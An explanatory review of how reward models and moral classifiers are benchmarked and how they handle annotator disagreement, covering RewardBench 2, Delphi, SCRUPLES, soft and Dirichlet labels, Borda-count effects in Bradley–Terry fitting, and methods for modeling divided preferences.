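The usual way to test a reward model is to have it score several replies to a prompt and check whether the best one gets the highest score. The original RewardBench used pairs, so guessing would earn 50%. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one good reply and three bad ones, so guessing would earn only 25%. Its six categories are factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. The highest score that Malik and colleagues report is 84.1%, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. This model scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as a request to answer without using the letter "u".

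The ties category comes closest to testing for a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should score all of them above every wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be wider than the spread among the right ones. A model can pass without a fixed zero, because the test only compares answers to the same question, but picking a single best answer is not enough. The Skywork model scored 81.2% in this category, and another model reached 90.6%.

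More recent results show how much the choice of test matters. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared a related Skywork model with general-purpose language models acting as judges. The table gives the Skywork model's results beside those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Guessing | Skywork V2 8B | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,500 pairs) | 50% | 94.0% | 92.5% |
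| RewardBench 2 (sample of 100 prompts) | 25% | 79.0% | 75.0% |
| RM-Bench, where the worse answer is more elaborate | 50% | 70.6% | 90.1% |
| JudgeBench (350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, math and code) | 50% | 71.1% | 93.1% |

The small reward model is competitive on ordinary preferences, where the difference on RewardBench 2 is too small to mean much with 100 prompts. It falls far behind when the task requires checking whether an answer is correct, or when the worse answer has the more impressive style. Older reward models did even worse. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of bias in reward models, lists one from an earlier Skywork generation that scored 42.1% on the hard part of RM-Bench. This is below chance, so the model must often have rewarded style over substance.

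A high benchmark score does not guarantee a good policy. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and success at picking the best of 16 replies that a language model had already written. The score was a much weaker predictor of results in PPO training. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the top scorers hardly improved the policy because their developers had built them from a different language model than the one being trained.

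The five standard benchmarks have no category for moral judgment. Wang and colleagues describe them as covering chat, instruction following, mathematics, code, reasoning, factuality and safety. Safety is the closest category, but in RewardBench 2 it means recognizing when a chatbot should refuse a request and when it should comply. Malik and colleagues also kept that category conservative where users might disagree about the right response, much as ETHICS left out divisive cases. A safety score of 96.7% therefore doesn't measure moral correctness any more than Delphi's 92.8% does, and it covers a narrower range of conduct.

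Newer benchmarks mostly extend the comparisons to particular fields, such as law in *LegalRewardBench* (2026). *OSReward* (2026) instead tests verdicts on single attempts. Each of 27 AI judges receives the record of a program's attempt at a computer task and classifies it as a success or a failure. The benchmark counts wrongly rejected successes separately from wrongly accepted failures, which shows whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. To test a Bradley–Terry reward model this way, someone would first have to choose a cutoff score for success.

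## What do moral classifiers do when annotators disagree?

A classifier trained on verdicts has a boundary between "okay" and "wrong", which a reward model lacks, but people draw that boundary in different places. In the running example, six of ten annotators call reading a partner's messages wrong and four call it okay. The classifier's developers have to decide whether to treat the four judgments as errors or train the model to predict the split.

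### Ways to handle a split vote

The simplest solution is to leave out cases on which annotators disagree, as ETHICS does, but some disagreement remains. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people label each of 500 cases drawn from ETHICS, and on average two people gave the same verdict 88.1% of the time. (The team chose cases that depend on moral considerations and not just on facts, so the set may be harder than the original.) A classifier trained only on clear-cut cases also gets no examples of contested ones, such as mercy killing, which its users may well ask about.

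A majority vote keeps the case and labels it "wrong". With ten annotators this result is fairly stable, but moral datasets often have only three to five answers per case. Of the 120 ways to pick three people from the ten in the example, 40 produce a majority for "okay", and either label would look equally certain. Researchers still use the method, sometimes with a warning. Machidon and colleagues use the majority of three as their reference but say that it is not the moral truth.

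Delphi's "discretionary" class is a judgment that an action is up to the individual, so it isn't a neutral place to put cases that divide annotators. Ten annotators could all agree that what to eat for breakfast is discretionary. If developers put a divided case in that class, such as reading a partner's messages, they would be siding with the four annotators who permit it against the six who don't.

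For Social Chemistry, crowdworkers separately estimated how many people would agree with a rule of thumb, on a scale from almost nobody to everybody, with "controversial" in the middle. Workers could disagree about these estimates too. Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, give the example of "It's okay to have abortion". Three of five workers chose "controversial", one thought the rule was a common belief, and one thought that people believe it only occasionally. Delphi's training did not use these estimates.

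Developers can also keep every answer as a separate example, as the Delphi team did with some of the data for a later version, Delphi+. The running example would then appear ten times, six times with "wrong" and four times with "okay". Or they can use a single example with a soft label of 60% "wrong" and 40% "okay". If p is the probability that the model gives to "wrong", the average loss is the same in both cases:

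loss = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

This loss, called cross-entropy, is lowest at p = 0.6, where it equals 0.67. It rises to 1.23 if the model gives "wrong" a probability of 95%. With a majority label, the loss would be −ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training would push the model toward certainty on a case that splits people six to four. Using separate examples instead of soft labels changes only how much weight each case gets, since a case with ten copies counts ten times as much as a case with one.

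### What Delphi did

Accounts of Delphi differ on how it treated disagreement. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), an early critique, reports in its discussion of the Norm Bank that the Delphi team collected three annotations per example and used the majority as the "gold label", the answer that counts as correct. But the same passage describes crowdworkers rating whether the model's answers were plausible. Those ratings could be used to evaluate Delphi, but they would not produce labels for training.

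The 2022 version of the Delphi paper, which appeared after this critique, supports that reading. In it, Jiang and colleagues write that the Norm Bank inherits its judgments from the source datasets "as is", and they describe the vote of three only as a step in testing Delphi's answers. Their own wording may have added to the confusion, since they later mention a "gold standard built from majority vote in our test set".

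Much of the Norm Bank was probably labeled without a vote. Social Chemistry has 365,000 sets of attributes for its 292,000 rules of thumb. If every rule has at least one set, at least three-quarters of the rules have exactly one, and a single person's answer became the label. Delphi's training data could still contain disagreement, because each situation has nearly three rules on average and different workers may have written conflicting rules about similar acts.

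In the evaluation, an answer that one of the three raters rejected counted the same as one that all three accepted, so the 92.8% figure doesn't show how many passing answers were contested.

### Predicting the split

Two members of the Delphi team had earlier helped build a dataset around disagreement. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) collects 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters reply with one of five standard answers, and the researchers counted 626,714 of these judgments. In a sample of the data, 54.4% of judgments blamed the other person, 29.8% blamed the poster, 4.8% blamed everybody, 8.9% blamed nobody, and 2.1% asked for more information. The median anecdote has eight judgments. In one anecdote, the poster shut the door on an insurance salesperson before the visitor could speak, and all seven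 commenters sided with the poster.

Commenters' votes are less independent than annotators' answers. The researchers counted only direct replies to the post to make the votes more independent, but a commenter can still read what others have written.

For the second part of SCRUPLES, Lourie and colleagues made 10,000 pairs of actions by randomly matching actions from the anecdotes. At least five crowdworkers judged which action in each pair was less ethical. For example, all five thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The researchers first screened the workers with a program that rates their reliability by how often they agree with others. This removes careless workers, but it could also remove thoughtful people with unusual views. Delphi's training data did not include the anecdotes or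 their vote counts.

A model must predict how the votes on each case will divide. No model can reach zero loss, because even the exact split does not reveal which answer a particular person gave. To find a realistic target, Lourie and colleagues estimated the score of an ideal predictor that gives the true split for every case. Eight comments are too few to reveal the true split, so they fitted a distribution of likely splits to the whole dataset. They then updated it with the votes on each case and averaged the ideal predictor's score over the splits that remained plausible. In simulated data resembling the anecdotes, the estimate was within 0.6% of the ideal predictor's actual score. With only three annotators per case, the error reached 3.1%.

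The table gives results on the final test set. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a predictor picks the most common answer, with each possible answer counting equally. RoBERTa is a language model from 2019.

| Predictor | Anecdotes, F1 | Anecdotes, cross-entropy | Pairs, F1 | Pairs, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every answer | – | 1.61 | – | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa, best version by cross-entropy | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
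| People | 0.49 | – | 0.80 | – |
| Estimated best possible | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

On the pairs, RoBERTa closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing and the best possible cross-entropy. On the anecdotes, reading the story helped it very little. A program that ignored the story and always predicted the overall frequencies of the five answers would do almost as well, scoring about 1.1. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty was following a complicated story, since the same models did much better at judging short descriptions of acts.

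### A divided public or an unsure model

A probability of 60% for "wrong" is ambiguous. It could be a confident prediction that about six people in ten would call the act wrong, or a prediction that nearly everyone would agree, with uncertainty about which answer they would give. Lourie and colleagues separated these two meanings by changing the model's last layer to output a positive number for each answer instead of a probability. These numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible split among annotators is.

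With two answers, there are two parameters, a for "wrong" and b for "okay". The predicted share for "wrong" is a / (a + b), and a larger a + b means more certainty about that share. Parameters of (6, 4) and (0.6, 0.4) both predict 60%. With (6, 4), the true share has a roughly 80% probability of being between 40% and 80%. With (0.6, 0.4), that probability is only about 27%, and most of the remaining probability is on shares close to 0% or 100%.

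The difference also shows in what each model predicts after hearing some of the answers:

P(next annotator says "wrong") = (a + "wrong" answers so far) / (a + b + all answers so far)

Both models start with a 60% probability that an annotator will answer "wrong". If the first annotator does, the probability for the next one rises to 7/11, or 64%, in the model with (6, 4) and to 1.6/2, or 80%, in the model with (0.6, 0.4). Multiplying the probabilities of successive answers gives the probability of any set of answers. The probability that all ten annotators give the same answer is about 4% in the first model and about 38% in the second.

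The training loss, called the Dirichlet-multinomial loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual votes. Calculating it requires vote counts. If a case has only one annotator, both models predict 60% and receive the same loss, so training can't distinguish between them. Most of Social Chemistry would therefore have been of little use to this method.

Lourie and colleagues compared this loss with simpler ones on data they had held back for development. The table gives cross-entropy for RoBERTa.

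| What the model learned from | Anecdotes | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.043 | 0.578 |
| Every judgment as a separate example | 1.045 | 0.570 |
| Soft label | 1.027 | 0.570 |
| Vote counts with the Dirichlet-multinomial loss | 1.027 | 0.570 |

Keeping the disagreement usually helped, but by less than 2%. Treating each judgment as a separate example did not help on the anecdotes, probably because a few popular posts have thousands more judgments than others and dominated the training. Soft labels did as well as the Dirichlet version and got a better F1 on the anecdotes (0.346 against 0.296). This comparison does not test the main attraction of the Dirichlet output, which is that it also expresses how certain the model is about the shares it predicts. Cross-entropy depends only on the predicted shares, so a model would get the same score even if that certainty were badly wrong.

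### Delphi's confidence on political questions

Delphi has no Dirichlet output, but it assigns a probability to each class. If these probabilities reflected disagreement, they would be more even on questions that divide people. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (Rystrøm, 2023) tested this with questions about social issues from ISideWith, a website that matches users to political parties. Rystrøm turned the questions into statements, such as "Hate speech should be protected under the First Amendment", and had GPT-3.5 reword them, because small changes in wording can alter a model's answer.

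Rystrøm measured Delphi's uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities for yes, no and neutral. The entropy is scaled to be 0 if one answer gets all the probability and 1 if all three get equal amounts. The measure of public division was 4 × (share saying yes) × (share saying no), which is 1 for an even split, 0.96 for 60 to 40 and 0.36 for 90 to 10.

The audit found no relation between the entropy of Delphi's answers and how divided the site's users were (p = 0.37). Most answers had low entropy whether or not users disagreed, and the few uncertain answers were spread over both divisive and settled questions.

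That pattern is better evidence than the p-value, because Rystrøm's regression would probably have found no relation even if there were one. The regression gives each topic its own baseline, and public division is the same for every rewording of a topic. The baselines alone can therefore account for the division, which leaves almost nothing for Delphi's entropy to explain.

Rystrøm also compared Delphi's probability of "yes" with the share of each party's supporters who said yes. On average, Delphi was 11 percentage points closer to Democrats than to the site's users as a whole, and 14 points further from Republicans. For eight of the 12 parties, Delphi's distance from the party's supporters differed significantly from its distance from users overall.

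Delphi's overconfidence explains some of this. Suppose the public splits evenly on a question, while 90% of one party's supporters and 10% of another's say yes. If Delphi says yes with near certainty, it is about 10 points from the first party, 50 from the public and 90 from the second party. A confident model will nearly always be closer to some party than to a divided public. Overconfidence does not explain why that party was more often the Democrats, which Rystrøm suggests may be due to the age and gender of the crowdworkers.

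The opinion data are also limited, because people choose to visit ISideWith and its users are probably younger, richer and better educated than Americans in general. Rystrøm acknowledges that this makes it hard to separate bias in Delphi from bias in the website's figures. The questions are also about public policy, whereas Delphi learned mainly from judgments about everyday conduct. The audit gives good reason not to treat Delphi's confidence as a sign of consensus, but it measures Delphi's political leaning only roughly.

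### Modeling annotators one at a time

A soft label shows how many annotators dissented but not which ones. The four annotators who accept reading a partner's messages might be lenient about everything, or they might just care less than others about privacy. A model can learn the difference only if its training data show which annotator gave each answer.

*Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) describes several models that predict a particular person's verdict on a social situation from the situation and a sample of that person's writing. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran treat each annotator's answers as a separate prediction task. Wan and colleagues report that this method did at least as well as training on combined labels.

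Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, tried two versions of the idea on 35,108 tweets. Twenty-three trained annotators had marked which moral values each tweet expressed, such as care or loyalty, and whether it expressed the virtue or the matching vice. The simpler version gives each annotator a constant for each label, which raises or lowers the predicted probability of that label. For a choice between "okay" and "wrong", each annotator would have their own boundary b in the logistic regression formula, so a strict annotator and a lenient one could weigh the features of an act the same way and still reach different verdicts. The more complex version also gives each annotator their own weights.

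Without information about the annotator, the model's average F1 was 62.6 out of 100. The constants raised it to 66.8, and the individual weights raised it to 72.8. Some improvement is unsurprising, since a model without this information has to make the same prediction for everyone. But the size of the second gain suggests that the annotators differed in more than strictness. Their task was to identify the values in a tweet, so the differences may partly reflect labeling habits, and people who label tweets differently could still agree about right and wrong.

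Once a model can predict individuals' answers, developers can choose whose answers to combine. Gordon and colleagues call this jury learning. Developers specify which people or groups sit on a jury and in what proportions, and the classifier predicts the jury's decision. Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of another call reading the messages wrong. A jury with equal numbers from both would call it wrong by 60% to 40%. If the second group had four-fifths of the seats, 52% would call it okay. Jury learning doesn't determine which jury is right, but it makes the choice explicit. In an ordinary dataset, the mix of annotators depends on who took the job.

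It is less clear how much people's backgrounds help to predict their answers. Wan and colleagues trained models to predict how much annotators would disagree, using five datasets that included Social Chemistry and the SCRUPLES pairs, and found that information such as gender, ethnicity and education improved the predictions. But a 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, cited by Ren and colleagues, found that such gains often come from learning how particular annotators behave rather than from patterns shared by a whole group. If so, developers may learn little about a group's other members from a jury chosen to represent the group.

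Researchers now treat disagreement as two standard prediction tasks. One is to predict the share of annotators who give each answer, and the other is to predict each individual's answer. A competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) scored entrants separately on each. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models predict each annotator's answer, then added up those predictions to estimate the shares. The resulting soft labels were competitive with those from other methods.

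### How well newer models predict disagreement

General-purpose language models have much the same problem as Delphi. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgments, about 32 each, from the forum that SCRUPLES had used. They reworded the posts and kept only those that GPT-4o-mini did not recognize as coming from the forum, to reduce the risk that models would repeat comments from their training data. They then asked each of ten models about every dilemma once per human judgment, and compared the share of "acceptable" answers from the model with the share from people.

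OpenAI's models came closest, but their shares were still off by 25 percentage points on average. Pooling answers from several different models reduced this to 22 points. All the models did well when people largely agreed. On the most evenly split dilemmas, the error rose to about 34 points for OpenAI's models and 30 for the pool, because on many of them even the best models gave the same answer nearly every time, usually "acceptable". These models, which include o1 and o3-mini, are now old. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from Takemoto (2024) on the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Larger models favored the same options as most people, but they did so almost without exception, while people's preferences were less absolute.

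Russo and colleagues also looked at the reasons behind the judgments, using Value Kaleidoscope, a classifier that Sorensen and colleagues published in 2024. It identifies the values, rights and duties that a text mentions, without giving a verdict on the act. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' total. Prompting models with values sampled from those that people mention on the same topic improved the match with human judgments by 64.3%.

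More recent models also give less varied reasons than people do. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict 88% to 89% of the time. Respondents who called an everyday act wrong also picked the moral principles it violated, such as keeping promises or avoiding harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between two respondents' choices averaged 0.69 for two models, 0.42 for two people, and 0.35 for a person and a model. Two people who cast the same vote may therefore have quite different reasons, which neither a majority label nor a soft label records.

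Soft labels also have drawbacks. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested them on detecting sexism in Arabic comments, a related task in which annotators often disagree. Models trained on soft labels matched the annotators better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones, and they predicted disagreement on more comments than the annotators actually disagreed about. They were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency program at predicting which comments would divide people.

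## What do reward models do when annotators disagree?

A Bradley–Terry reward model treats a split vote as noise around scores that all annotators share. If 60% of annotators prefer one reply and 40% prefer another, the model scores the first about 0.4 higher, as if the 40% had chosen by chance rather than because they hold different values. The model can predict the vote on this pair correctly, but errors appear when the same scores also have to fit other pairs.

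### How often annotators disagree

In well-known preference datasets, two people who compare the same two replies pick the same one roughly 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI study, reports 72% agreement among its annotators. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the annotators who supplied the training data and 77.3% in a separate group who had not taken the screening test. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) calls poor. *TaP* (2025), another preference dataset, reports close to 80% on a sample of 300 comparisons.

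These averages reveal little about individual pairs. A rate of 72.6% would result if every pair split annotators about 84 to 16, or if annotators were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

Some of the disagreement depends on how developers ask the question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who made a single overall choice agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% and 66.53%, presumably because they no longer had to weigh one against the other. Agreement also rises with discussion. The researchers in the summarization study agreed 73% of the time overall, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed.

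### When the majority's favorite loses

Suppose a user asks whether to read a partner's messages, and a chatbot writes three replies. Reply A says never to read them and to talk to the partner instead. Reply B says to talk first and read the messages only if the partner refuses to answer. Reply C says to read them now. Sixty percent of the annotators rank the replies A, B, C, and the other forty percent rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each reply wins.

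| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Annotators prefer reply A to reply B by 60 to 40, and prefer A to reply C by the same margin, but B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison puts B first, with scores of 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. It predicts that 58% of annotators will choose B over A, but 60% choose A. Its other two predictions are off by about 18 percentage points each. More data would not fix these errors, because no set of scores fits all three results.

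Training a policy on these scores magnifies the error. If the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, and β is 0.05, the best policy writes B about 450 times as often as A.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the result is general. With unlimited data, equal numbers of every comparison and scores free to take any value, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their average win rate. The Borda count, an old voting rule, produces the same ranking. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. B earns an average of 1.4 points, A 1.2 and C 0.4, twice their average win rates.

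The proof covers more than differences between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator received. Whatever the hidden context is, the standard fit combines its effects by Borda count.

As with circular preferences, the ranking also depends on the mix of comparisons. In the example, A and B tie if half of all comparisons are between them, and A comes first if the share is higher. The amount of data about C therefore decides whether A or B wins, even though nobody thinks C is the best reply. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem persists with unlimited data and also affects DPO. In one of its examples, raising a third reply's share of the sampled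 replies from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

Annotators could also exploit the rule. If slightly more than a third of the people who favor A falsely chose C over B, the average for B would drop below 60% and A would come first.

### Is the compromise a mistake?

A defender of B could point out that no annotator ranks it last. Choosing B over A gives 60% of annotators their second choice instead of their first, but gives the other 40% their first choice instead of their last. If each step in a ranking matters equally, the gains are larger than the losses. When a chatbot advises millions of people, a reply that everyone can accept may be better than one that a large minority rejects.

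But one step in a ranking may matter more than another, and comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on paying for college. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poor students, while the few who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it. The Borda count favors leaving the information out, although including it would do more good on average. The researchers also warn that giving full weight to intense preferences can let people with extreme views decide the outcome.

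Compromise can also produce a result that hardly anybody wants. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups of readers. One strongly favors long summaries, one strongly favors short ones, and one slightly prefers a medium length. Medium summaries have the lowest average value but narrowly the highest Borda count, winning 50.3% of their comparisons. The researchers found a similar pattern in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When they grouped respondents by political leaning, the third of the four answers had the highest Borda count, although no group liked it best. "Not at all likely" had the highest average of the groups' estimated scores. Modestly changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed the Borda winner.

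Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from comparisons with hidden context can correctly rank options by their average value for every population. The standard fit does rank them correctly if the hidden differences are independent and affect every option in the same way. Moral disagreements often don't meet these conditions, because people can agree about most replies and be bitterly divided over a few.

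B may be a reasonable choice, but in ordinary RLHF the ranking follows from a formula and the mix of pairs in the data, not from anyone's decision. Whether developers should deliberately pick a voting rule instead is a separate debate.

### What annotators disagree about

The standard treatment of disagreement would be harmless if most of it came from carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked this on two datasets whose creators had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies, with four annotators per pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators per pair who rated each reply from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators favored different replies and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in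 HelpSteer2.

The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labeled another 50 pairs from each. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Type | What divided the annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A request with more than one reasonable interpretation | 20% | 22% |
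| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the model is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
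| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Style or an unclear task influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Errors, which annotators may miss or judge more or less severely, played a part in only 14% of disagreements in one sample and 24% in the other. These percentages are rough because the samples were small and the three researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that disagreement is mostly noise.

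Most of these disagreements are not about morality. The moral ones mostly involve refusals. In one, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and annotators chose between a reply that listed some and one that said there were none. HelpSteer2 has almost no disagreements of this kind, so a reward model trained on it would learn little about them.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how reward models score pairs of replies that divided annotators. One model, trained on HelpSteer2, predicted the rating annotators would give each reply. The average gap between its predicted ratings for the better and worse reply was 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed and 0.86 on pairs that most of them called ties. On pairs where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34, which is closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties.

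Small gaps between scores did not help to identify divided pairs. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen divided pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair, where guessing would score 0.5. Their Bradley–Terry models, trained on majority votes, scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training on every annotation instead did no better (0.44 and 0.49), though on MultiPref it lowered the model's average confidence on agreed pairs from 79% to 67%.

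Language models used as judges behaved similarly. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When annotators were split between a reply that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Developers who replace human annotators with such a judge would get a consistent answer to a question on which people disagree, and the data would not show the disagreement.

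### What pairwise choices cannot reveal

Developers might respond to a split vote by collecting more answers to average out noise, training separate models for different groups, or having the chatbot ask the user what they want. The right response depends on why the vote is split, but Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't reveal the reason. The table applies their result to a vote of 60% to 40%, where three different explanations predict exactly the same votes.

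| Explanation | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, gives different answers | Would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans 60–40 | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| Two groups with firm, opposite views | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% firmly prefer the winner, 80% have no preference and guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

The last two columns show how to tell the explanations apart. Asking the same person twice reveals lasting disagreement. If each choice counts as +1 or −1, every annotator has an average answer m between those values, and

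disagreement between annotators − disagreement of annotators with themselves = (variance of m) / 2

With two firm groups, the variance is 0.96 and the difference is 48 percentage points. When everyone leans the same way, both are zero. Letting people decline to choose shows how many have no preference, but it does not distinguish a tie from a dilemma they cannot resolve.

Saravanan and colleagues tested this on simulated data. A program given only forced choices did little better than chance at deciding whether to reduce noise, personalize, or ask for more information. A program that was also given abstentions and answers to repeated questions reliably chose correctly. The researchers have not tried the method on real annotators, who might remember their first answer and repeat it, making their views look firmer than they are.

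Collecting more comparisons doesn't necessarily reveal how annotators' preferences differ. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove that if each annotator makes only one pairwise choice, even infinitely many annotators aren't enough to identify the hidden preference types among them. Suppose half of the annotators give long, medium and short replies scores of 3, 0 and −3, while the other half give them −3, 0 and 3. The annotators then split evenly on every comparison, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

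Offering a third option can be enough to distinguish these annotators from people who don't care. If they pick their favorite of the three replies, they choose the medium one only about 5% of the time, while people who didn't care would choose it a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on an earlier econometrics result that choices among three or more options identify the full distribution of types, even with one choice per person. The result assumes that each person's score for a reply is a weighted sum of known features, and that the replies vary enough in those features. Many varied pairwise choices from each person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features and could be enormous for a realistic reward model.

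*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference and estimates how reliably each annotator reports it. This makes sense if annotators disagree mainly because some are careless. If they disagree because their values differ, the method could classify a consistent minority as unreliable and give their answers less weight. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead adds data on how long people take to choose, since a quick choice may indicate a strong preference.

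### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is to have the reward model output a range of scores for each reply. In one version, the model gives each reply an average μ and a spread σ, and predicts

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ converts its input to a probability using the normal distribution. A large spread moves the prediction toward 50% even if the averages are far apart, so the model can mark a reply as divisive.

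The researchers tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on both kinds of choice without labelling which was which, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The standard model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. A model that output a range of scores did so 32.1% of the time, but only 13.4% when the researchers ranked replies by the bottom 1% of each range. Ranked this way, it predicted which reply people found more helpful 66.2% of the time, slightly below the standard model's 68.2%.

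Ranking replies by the bottom of the range avoids those that anyone might strongly object to. This is sensible when a reply might give instructions for making a weapon. On a contested moral question, it would favor replies that offend no one, and these may be evasive.

Zhang and colleagues improved the method by also training on ties and on the strength of each preference. Their version scored 0.62 at identifying divided pairs in MultiPref, compared with 0.55 for the original and 0.46 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Another of their models, which predicts how many annotators will give each mark from 1 to 5, scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Neither lost much accuracy at predicting which reply people prefer. But even at 0.65, a model given one divided pair and one agreed pair misidentifies the divided one about a third of the time. The predicted spread of opinion also doesn't show which annotators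 disagree, or whether they would give the same answer on another day.

### Separate models for separate groups

Chidambaram and colleagues use a mixture model to try to find groups of annotators without specifying them in advance. They start with several copies of a policy, one for each group. They estimate from each annotator's choices how likely that person is to belong to each group, then retrain each copy with more weight on its group's likely members, and repeat both steps.

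The results so far are mixed. One experiment used real opinion polls to simulate users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The best of the separate models predicted choices more accurately than a single model for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan, but slightly less accurately for Indonesia and Mexico. Another experiment used three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per user. Accuracy for the two opposites rose from 51.5% and 55.0% with pairwise choices to 58.4% for both with three-way choices. The theory predicts this improvement, but models trained on users whose personalities were known reached 76.0% and 77.3%.

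Dividing people into more groups doesn't always improve a reward model. In *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a mixture of two groups improved on the standard fit, but performance declined with three or five, perhaps because each group had too little data. The sign estimator itself keeps a single score but fits it differently, and it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences by about 40%. No method can recover the average for every population, so its success must depend on how people's preferences vary.

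A company that releases one chatbot still has to combine the groups' scores. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed training the policy to maximize the score of whichever group is worst off, an approach called max–min. Shirali and colleagues object that max–min depends on numbers that comparisons do not determine. Suppose the majority in the three-reply example scores A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and the minority scores them at 0, 2 and 1. The lowest scores are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so max–min picks B. Adding 5 to all of the minority's scores would fit the comparisons just as well, because scores have no fixed zero. The lowest scores would then be 2, 1 and 0, and max–min would pick A. Shirali and colleagues prove that if a reply's combined score depends only on the scores the groups give that reply, then under mild conditions only a weighted average of those scores avoids this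 problem.

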